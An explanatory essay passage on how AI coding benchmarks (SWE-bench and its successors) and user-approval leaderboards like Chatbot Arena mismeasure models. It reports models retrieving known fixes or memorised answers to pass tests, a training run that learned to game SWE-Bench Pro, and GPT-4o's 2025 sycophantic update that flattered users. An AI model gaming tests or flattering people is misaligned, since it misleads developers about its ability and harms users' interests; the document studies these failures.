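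Freiesleben and Zezulka, using the theory of psychological testing, similarly conclude that the evidence on ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more than claims about how often a model is right. A developer who is hill-climbing only needs to know which version is better, so a measure can be useful even if it estimates ability poorly. ImageNet worked well for comparing networks that learned from the same labels and would be used on similar photographs. But a clinic that wants to know how many patients a network will misdiagnose has to measure that on its own scans.

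## SWE-bench: a coding test replaced twice

SWE-bench became the standard test of whether AI can fix faults in real software. Programming looks easier to measure than common sense because a computer can run the code and check the result, as SWE-bench does. In under three years, OpenAI helped filter out the test's bad tasks, abandoned the filtered version for a successor, and then withdrew support for that too.

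### From a bug report to a task

Open-source programmers keep each project's code in a *repository*, usually on the website GitHub. Anyone who finds a fault or wants a new feature can open an *issue* describing it. Somebody then writes a change to the code, called a *patch*, and submits it as a *pull request*. If the project's maintainers accept the patch, they *merge* it into the main code. A careful programmer includes new tests with the patch, which are short programs that check whether the fault is fixed.

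Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a coding test from this history. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and required at least one test to go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

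In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix. It doesn't see the fix or the tests. It submits a patch, which the testers apply before running two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the model has solved the problem. *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after, so they should show whether the model has broken something else. The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

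Here the target property is the ability to fix real software faults, and the proxy is the share of tasks in which all the tests pass. The proxy's weak point is that a programmer wrote each task's tests to check one particular fix, but SWE-bench uses them to grade any fix a model writes after reading only the issue.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Because models train on public code, Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing results on tasks from before 2023 with results on newer ones. When given the files that needed changing, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. Most other models also showed little difference. This was reassuring, but results from models that solved about one task in twenty were weak evidence about later models.

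### SWE-bench Verified and the first audit

By August 2024 the best systems solved 20% of SWE-bench. OpenAI was using the benchmark to track risks from autonomous AI, and it suspected that unfair tasks were making models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The test requires the function to warn users that the setting is being phased out, and the warning must use the exact words the maintainers agreed on in a later discussion. A model that has read only the issue could hardly guess that wording.

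OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to remove it. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the remainder, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

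The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified. Verified's tasks are somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing unfair tasks clearly contributed to the increase. The filter probably removed some fair tasks too, as OpenAI acknowledged. If every discarded task had been impossible, a model that solved 33.2% of the remaining tasks would have scored about 10.5% on the original set, not 16%.

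Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that just 5% to 10% of the new benchmark's tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and found 14 invalid. They were more concerned that the benchmark was narrow. Nearly half of its tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. Brand and Denain argued that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized faults in Python projects, but that the test leaves out much of an engineer's work, such as designing systems.

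Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

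Most of these were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, *narrow* tests require details of the code that the issue doesn't mention, so they reject solutions that work. In 18.8%, *wide* tests check for behaviour beyond the issue's requirements. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of how software is organised. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores *type hints*, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable should hold. If the code contains `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

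The person who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the project's test file imports that function by name. A model could solve the problem without a separate function, or with one called `read_type_hint`. In either case Python cannot import `get_annotation` when it loads the test file, so it stops with an error before running any of the tests. The attempt fails even if it produces exactly the diagram the user wanted. A model can pass only if it uses the same name, either by chance or because the fix was in its training data.

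The example of a wide test comes from a pull request to SymPy, an algebra library, that fixed three faults in the same function. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so models often fix the described fault and still fail.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Its method was also bound to miss most tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions, because it selected tasks that a model failed, and such tests make a task easier to pass.

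### What the models remembered

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Its written reasoning on a Django task gives one clue to how it did this. The task's tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of this name in about version 4.1, and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check for it.

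GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's release notes without ever seeing the benchmark. Each SWE-bench task uses an earlier version of a project's code, so ordinary knowledge of the project's later changes can reveal the answer.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task description, the human fix and the tests, and it had up to 15 turns to draw out details it had not supplied. Another model judged how much each answer revealed, and a further check screened for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task description. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the faulty pattern that Django had used to check usernames, the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change.

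This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but it does not show how many points they gained from it. OpenAI published no count of contaminated tasks. Some fixes are so short that a competent programmer might write the same lines independently. In one of OpenAI's examples, the human fix is a two-line check for a missing username or password, and the hint to GPT-5.2 had already mentioned the missing username. The 31 unlikely successes are more informative, because the extra knowledge probably changed those results.

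OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the score, advised other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were available. It also pointed to privately written, expert-graded tests such as its own GDPval. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's low estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

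### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to prevent both contamination and unfair tests. They took their public tasks only from projects under strict *copyleft* licences, which they expected to deter AI companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from startups. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the startups, and the team keeps the other 858 secret to check for overfitting later.

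People made the tests fairer by rewriting the issues, adding lists of requirements and naming any functions that the tests expected. Naming the functions would have solved the problem with the pylint task. The tasks are also larger, with an average solution changing 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two in the original SWE-bench.

Deng and colleagues report that the best model solved 43.6% of the public tasks, while the best score on the startups' code was 17.8%. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the startups' code, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the startups' code being harder. Contamination of the public tasks could also produce a gap like this, and the scores alone are not enough to determine the cause.

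The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outside reviewer published an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, carried out with help from Claude, and judged the benchmark much worse than the one it was replacing. In many tasks the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to add a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. In another task, a model that follows the instructions correctly fails because the tests date from a time when the project's own code was wrong. A rule meaning "is not one of" should return true for the number 3 if 3 is missing from the list, but the test passes only if it returns false.

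According to OpenAI, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure is lower than the 43.6% that Deng and colleagues report, so differences in how testers ran the models may explain part of the rise.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes the company's second audit. An automated filter examined the public tasks' instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks.

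In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, could open each project, run its tests and investigate why models had failed. This access matters because an instruction that looks vague may be clear from the surrounding code. A researcher made the final judgement after several independent investigations of each task. In the other review, five experienced software engineers assessed each task and formed their own opinions before consulting the automated analysis. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

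The audit found four main kinds of fault:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the instructions do not specify.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

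The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Even 9.4% may be too low, because the automated filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that are too easy produce few failures.

OpenAI blames the way the benchmark gets its tasks. Maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length, and the resulting tests are meant to check that change, so the issue, code and tests do not always form a self-contained exam. OpenAI retracted its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro. It named no replacement, but called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models.

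### A score above the share of sound tasks

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% looks too high. Estimating the excess takes some care, because some faults make tasks harder and others make them easier.

Suppose that a fraction f of the tasks reject correct solutions. A model that solves every fair task, and passes none of the unfair ones, will score 1 − f. If a model scores S and S is higher than that, it must have passed unfair tasks amounting to at least

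S − (1 − f)

of the whole benchmark.

Tasks whose main fault is low-coverage tests do not belong in f, because a correct solution can pass them. Without them, f is 23.3% by the agents' count and 24.7% by the engineers' count, so skill alone would explain a score of at most 76.7% or 75.3%. The actual score of 80.3% is 3.6 to 5 points higher, or 26 to 37 tasks. The model probably passed more unfair tasks than that, since each fair task it failed must be offset by another unfair one it passed.

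This does not prove that a model cheated. The reviewers judged whether tasks were fair, and a model may sometimes pass an unfair task by guessing a function's name or following a common convention. But lucky guesses become a less plausible explanation as the excess grows, and a developer who sees an excess should check for leaked answers before accepting the score.

A score below the limit can also be inflated, because a model's failures on fair tasks can offset points it shouldn't have earned. On Verified, the 82 faulty tasks put the limit at 83.6%, if the unaudited tasks were all sound. The best score was below that, at 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely successes added 6.2 points to its own score.

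### Answers found during the test

Models can also look up an answer during the test, without having memorised it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an investigation by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model. An AI auditor, which was not told which attempts had passed, read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out.

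When Cursor blocked the sources of these answers, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

The score fell much less than the 63% figure might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score, but it lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with another leading model, which copied published solutions to solve 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds, when the researchers blocked GitHub.

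In ordinary work, an engineer who finds that somebody has already fixed a bug should usually use that fix. But most bugs that need fixing have no published solution, so a score that includes copied solutions overstates how well a model will do on those bugs.

Models can also learn this kind of shortcut during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a training run at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. Over one weekend of reinforcement learning, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much bigger models. The speed of the rise was a clue that something was wrong, and the team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks, which served as held-out checks, showed no such jump. They soon found the flaw.

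Leaks like these can change how models rank, because coding models differ greatly in how often they look up answers. By contrast, reusing the ImageNet test images barely changed rankings. Cursor also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering other programming languages. Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% with normal access, but lost by 71.6% to 76.1% with the leaks closed.

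The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions. After the firm replaced it with another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Some of that change may reflect the models' different strengths on the new tasks.

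### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a fair test with no leaks checks only whether code behaves as specified. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied whether passing code is good enough for a project to use.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, though with so few tasks the margin of error was 19 points either way. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

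| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed the tests were much more likely to have a working main function but about as likely to have other problems as those that failed. Four submissions are too few to establish this firmly. The researchers roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make a passing submission fit to merge, about a third of the average time for the original work. METR warned that hill-climbing on scores like these could encourage reward hacking and might not make programmers correspondingly more productive.

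In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 tasks. The oldest of the five models that wrote the code was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each submission. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since the models had no instructions to write proper ones.

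Maintainers do not always agree about what to merge, so METR included 47 of the original human fixes for comparison. The projects had merged all of these, but the maintainers in the study accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's submissions, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points higher on average by automated tests than by maintainers' decisions. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the submissions that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

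METR also expressed the difference as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models on the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last on the maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. These estimates are unstable because the tasks in Verified cover a narrow range of lengths.

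Some rejected submissions had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems, and points out that human programmers usually get to revise their work after feedback, while the models had one attempt. Other submissions failed to resolve the issue or broke something else, and passed every test only because the tests were incomplete.

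One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's first audit. When maintainers looked at submissions that had failed the tests, they found a valid patch for only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI had found material faults in well over half of its hard tasks. METR did not choose its 27 tasks at random, and they came from only three projects. OpenAI's engineers also considered whether a task was fair to any correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers judged particular patches, and a model can write a bad patch for an unfair task.

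The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the gap may be smaller for today's much stronger models.

### Separating the faults

The repair of SWE-Bench Pro helps show which problems came from the scoring. Dan and colleagues published a second version in October 2026, after 23 engineers had spent 404 hours checking suspected faults. They repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. In 223 cases the only specific repair was to the files that run the tests and read their results, so these totals do not mean that two-thirds of the tasks were unfair. When the team changed an instruction to fix a confirmed fault, a second engineer who had not seen the human solution had to solve the task from the new text.

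One of the repaired tasks asks a model to write code that lists the applications on a Mac. If the code cannot read an application's name, the hidden test expects it to report "Sample", but the old instructions led models to write code that reported "Sample.app". Every attempt failed until the instructions mentioned removing ".app", after which all five systems passed. This was *faulty scoring*, as were the narrow and wide tests in Verified and the strict tests and contradictory instructions in Pro. Tests that accept incomplete fixes are also faulty scoring, but they raise scores instead of lowering them.

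The memorised answers show that Verified was also a *worn-out measure*. Its tasks stayed the same while newer models learned more about the projects and their later history. Better marking does not solve this problem. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues suggested that researchers could keep adding issues created after a model was trained. The repaired version of Pro lacks this protection because its fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues block internet access during the test, but acknowledge that this cannot stop a model from remembering an answer.

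Cases where models find answers during the test are harder to classify. The shortcut existed from the start, as with a wrong measure, but Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from it, while newer models gained a great deal. The score therefore became a worse measure as models got better at finding answers. Testers can block this shortcut without replacing any of the tasks.

METR's findings about documentation, style and maintainability show that SWE-bench is a *wrong measure*, at least if the aim is code that a project would accept. The tests never checked these qualities, so a model could always raise its score without improving them. The benchmark better supports the more modest claim that a model can make software behave as specified.

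Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the tasks in the repaired version, or 99.4%. Dan and colleagues say that small differences between the leading systems' scores no longer indicate differences in ability, though the benchmark can still separate weaker systems. The claim about specified behaviour also needs some caution. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that the tests for 23 of them still accept a wrong fix.

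## User approval: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A computer can test a software patch, but no such test exists for a letter of condolence or advice about a quarrel. For requests like these, developers often ask people which answers they like. Approval is easy to collect in bulk, and the person who asked is well placed to say whether an answer helped. But people may also approve of an answer because it is long, is neatly laid out or agrees with them.

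### How votes become ratings

The research group LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in 2023 as a website where anyone can type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors ask whatever they like, so their prompts are closer to ordinary use than the questions in a fixed benchmark. New prompts arrive every day, which makes the test hard to memorise.

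Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that drew strong opponents. The site instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The published rating is the logarithm of the strength, on a scale where a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. A model twice as strong as its opponent should win two votes in three, and its rating is about 120 points higher. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4% of the votes.

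The fit pools all votes as if the mix of questions stayed the same, but it keeps changing. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, so their ratings rest on earlier questions. In a simulation with four models, retiring one while the questions were changing produced a different final ranking from keeping it.

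### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025. In the announcement, which the blogger Willison reprints, Meta advertised a leaderboard rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The model that developers could download was different. When LMArena added it to the site, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

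LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests for public review. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had not read the rules the way LMArena expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then changed its rules.

The drop from second to 32nd suggests how much tuning a model for votes can raise its ranking, though the two versions may also have differed in other ways. The drop doesn't show that the experimental version was worse at anything, since voters preferred it. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI and LMArena rank different sets of models, so 15th and 32nd are not directly comparable, but neither is close to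 second.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues identified 27 anonymous Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, before the launch, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. They found 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March, and none from academic labs. A company could test its variants privately, see their ratings and publish only the best.

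Each rating is based on a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on chance. If a company publishes only its highest rating, that rating will tend to be too high, even if all the variants are identical. A lightly tested model typically has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way, which means a standard error of about 10 points. The highest of 27 normally distributed scores is on average about two standard deviations above their mean. A company that submitted the same model 27 times could therefore expect its best rating to be about 20 points too high.

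Published estimates of the effect differ widely. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, and their paper gives one figure in its summary of findings and another in the main text. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure depended on a spread of ratings the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and gave a much smaller estimate. The last column of the table shows the spread that would produce each figure, assuming a normal distribution.

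| Estimate | Variants tested | Gain from publishing only the best | Standard deviation this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | about 100 points | about 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 50 points | about 27 points |
| LMArena, with 3,000 votes | 50 | about 11 points | about 5 points |

LMArena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 rating points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would therefore be rated about 14 points too high. To produce the larger figures, the variants would have to differ in their true win rates.

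Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, without telling the operators, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. The 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. But a company that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from that noise. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least some of it is probably real.

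LMArena argues that the luck soon disappears as new votes come in, and that any lasting gain must come from a better model. "A good benchmark should help people find the best model," it wrote. The regressional formula introduced earlier can separate luck from lasting gain. Suppose the true ratings of a company's 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck adds a standard deviation of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 18, and the best is about 36 points above average. With fresh votes, that variant's lead over the average would fall by about 11 points, to 25.

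LMArena is therefore right about the 11 points, but its argument is weaker for the other 25. Those points are a real lead in votes, but they aren't evidence that the chosen variant's answers are more accurate or useful. If voters tend to like long answers, new voters will too, and the variant with the longest answers will keep its lead however many votes come in.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules had been public. Singh and colleagues called the testing of many variants an unstated policy. LMSYS (2024) had announced in March of that year that companies could test unreleased models anonymously. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old wording left this unclear. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the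 leaderboard, and they began their study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its rivals. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, more than OpenAI or xAI.

### Training on the arena's own questions

Each test also gives the company data, because a company that connects its model to the site receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The prompts help companies prepare for the next month's votes because some recur. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

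To estimate how much training on this data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o, in place of human voters, compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model.

| Share of arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
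|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that this is not evidence of a gain on Chatbot Arena itself, since no people voted. The objection has some merit because, although ArenaHard's rankings correlate very closely with Chatbot Arena's, a correlation among existing models may not hold for models trained to do well on the test.

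The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as the held-out check, and took its flat scores as a sign of overfitting. That conclusion is a little too strong. There is no obvious reason why practice at answering visitors' questions would improve a model's knowledge of law or chemistry, but it might still help with ordinary requests outside the arena. A better check would have been open-ended questions from people who don't use the site, since they probably ask different things. One set of 33,000 arena conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

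### Style control

LMSYS had already wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. In August 2024 it introduced *style control*, which estimates how much of a rating comes from presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

They treat style as an extra player. For every pair of answers, they record the differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists, and the fit estimates a separate strength for each feature. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, those wins are attributed to length instead of to the models. They divide each difference by the total for the two answers, so 520 tokens (word fragments) against 500 counts as a difference of 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as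 0.33.

Length had a larger effect than the formatting features. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. According to The Decoder, style control lowered the experimental Maverick from second to fifth, so the features it measures explain only a small part of the gap between second place and 32nd.

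The adjustment can also remove too much. Li and colleagues point out that longer answers may be better, for example when a model writes out its reasoning on a hard problem, and their method can't distinguish a voter who likes length from one who likes the reasoning. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary an answer's length at random while keeping its content the same, and Li and colleagues said they hoped to run such trials.

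Other work supports the worry that style can hide errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Having evaluators judge qualities such as accuracy separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, significantly improved the judgements of language models but not those of crowd workers. Reward models can learn similar biases. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to bias a reward model significantly towards a format.

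### What the leaderboard has changed

Style control had become the normal setting by August 2025, when LMArena made an exception for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists other changes from that year. The site began to discard excess copies of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and to drop votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. Since September 2025, it has marked ratings based on votes from anonymous pre-release tests as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

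The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from April 2026. If a company releases a model early on the site, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it differs. This addresses the Maverick problem, but companies may still test several variants in private and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, for example to three. The preliminary label helps remove luck from a rating, but companies can still select for whatever voters like.

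In July 2026, Arena made a more ambitious change and began to check facts. Its system picks contests at random, extracts the claims in both answers that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The model whose claims have the higher average likelihood wins a separate "factuality" vote. An answer with no checkable claims can't lose to one that makes true claims, and it beats one whose claims are mostly false. Users can switch on a ranking that weights factuality at 25% and human votes at 75%.

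Arena labelled more than two million claims and found only a weak positive correlation between models' ratings from voters and their factual accuracy. Most of the models at the top of the voters' ranking fall as factuality gets more weight. Baidu's ernie-5.1 and Meta's muse-spark-1.1 fall heavily, while most of OpenAI's models rise. The AI fact-checkers make mistakes, and accuracy isn't all that people want, since a model could get a perfect factuality score by refusing to answer. Still, this is much more direct evidence than style control that votes are a poor measure of accuracy. Voters often ask about things they don't know, so they can't easily spot a false claim in a confident answer.

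Measures based on behaviour have had faults too. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces. One signal, steerability, measured whether a model fixed a mistake straight after a user complained. A model therefore earned no credit for getting everything right the first time, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the company corrected this in September.

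Arena has also started to use its votes as a training target. It says that since July 2026 it has given new models early ratings from a reward model that imitates human voters, then updated those ratings once real votes arrive. In October Arena announced that it had trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on five million votes combined with explicit quality criteria, and that the model had reached second place on Arena's image leaderboard. OpenAI had trained on approval in a similar way in spring 2025, with much worse results.

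### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its chatbots with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested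 it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training can favour an honest answer, which scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, or a flattering one, which scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.58 to 0.50. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.60 to 0.56. The flattering answer starts to win when the weight passes one third. Below that weight the thumbs signal does no harm in this example, so a developer who tests several small changes one at a time could approve them all and still end up with a combined weight above one third.

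OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't give the weights or estimate how sycophantic the model would have been without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. Memory may have made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. People press the feedback buttons just after reading an answer. That may be good enough for a question about a spreadsheet, because they can soon see whether the formula works. Someone who asks whether to leave a job won't know for months whether the advice was good, but knows immediately whether it was pleasant to read. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply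 personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so the buttons may have become a worse measure of how good the answers were.

### How far voters favour a cheerful tone

Arena's voters also favoured positive answers, which suggests that ChatGPT's users were not unusual. In 2025 Arena had a Gemini model classify the tone of chatbots' answers, from very negative to very positive, and compared the results with the votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% to 46%, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

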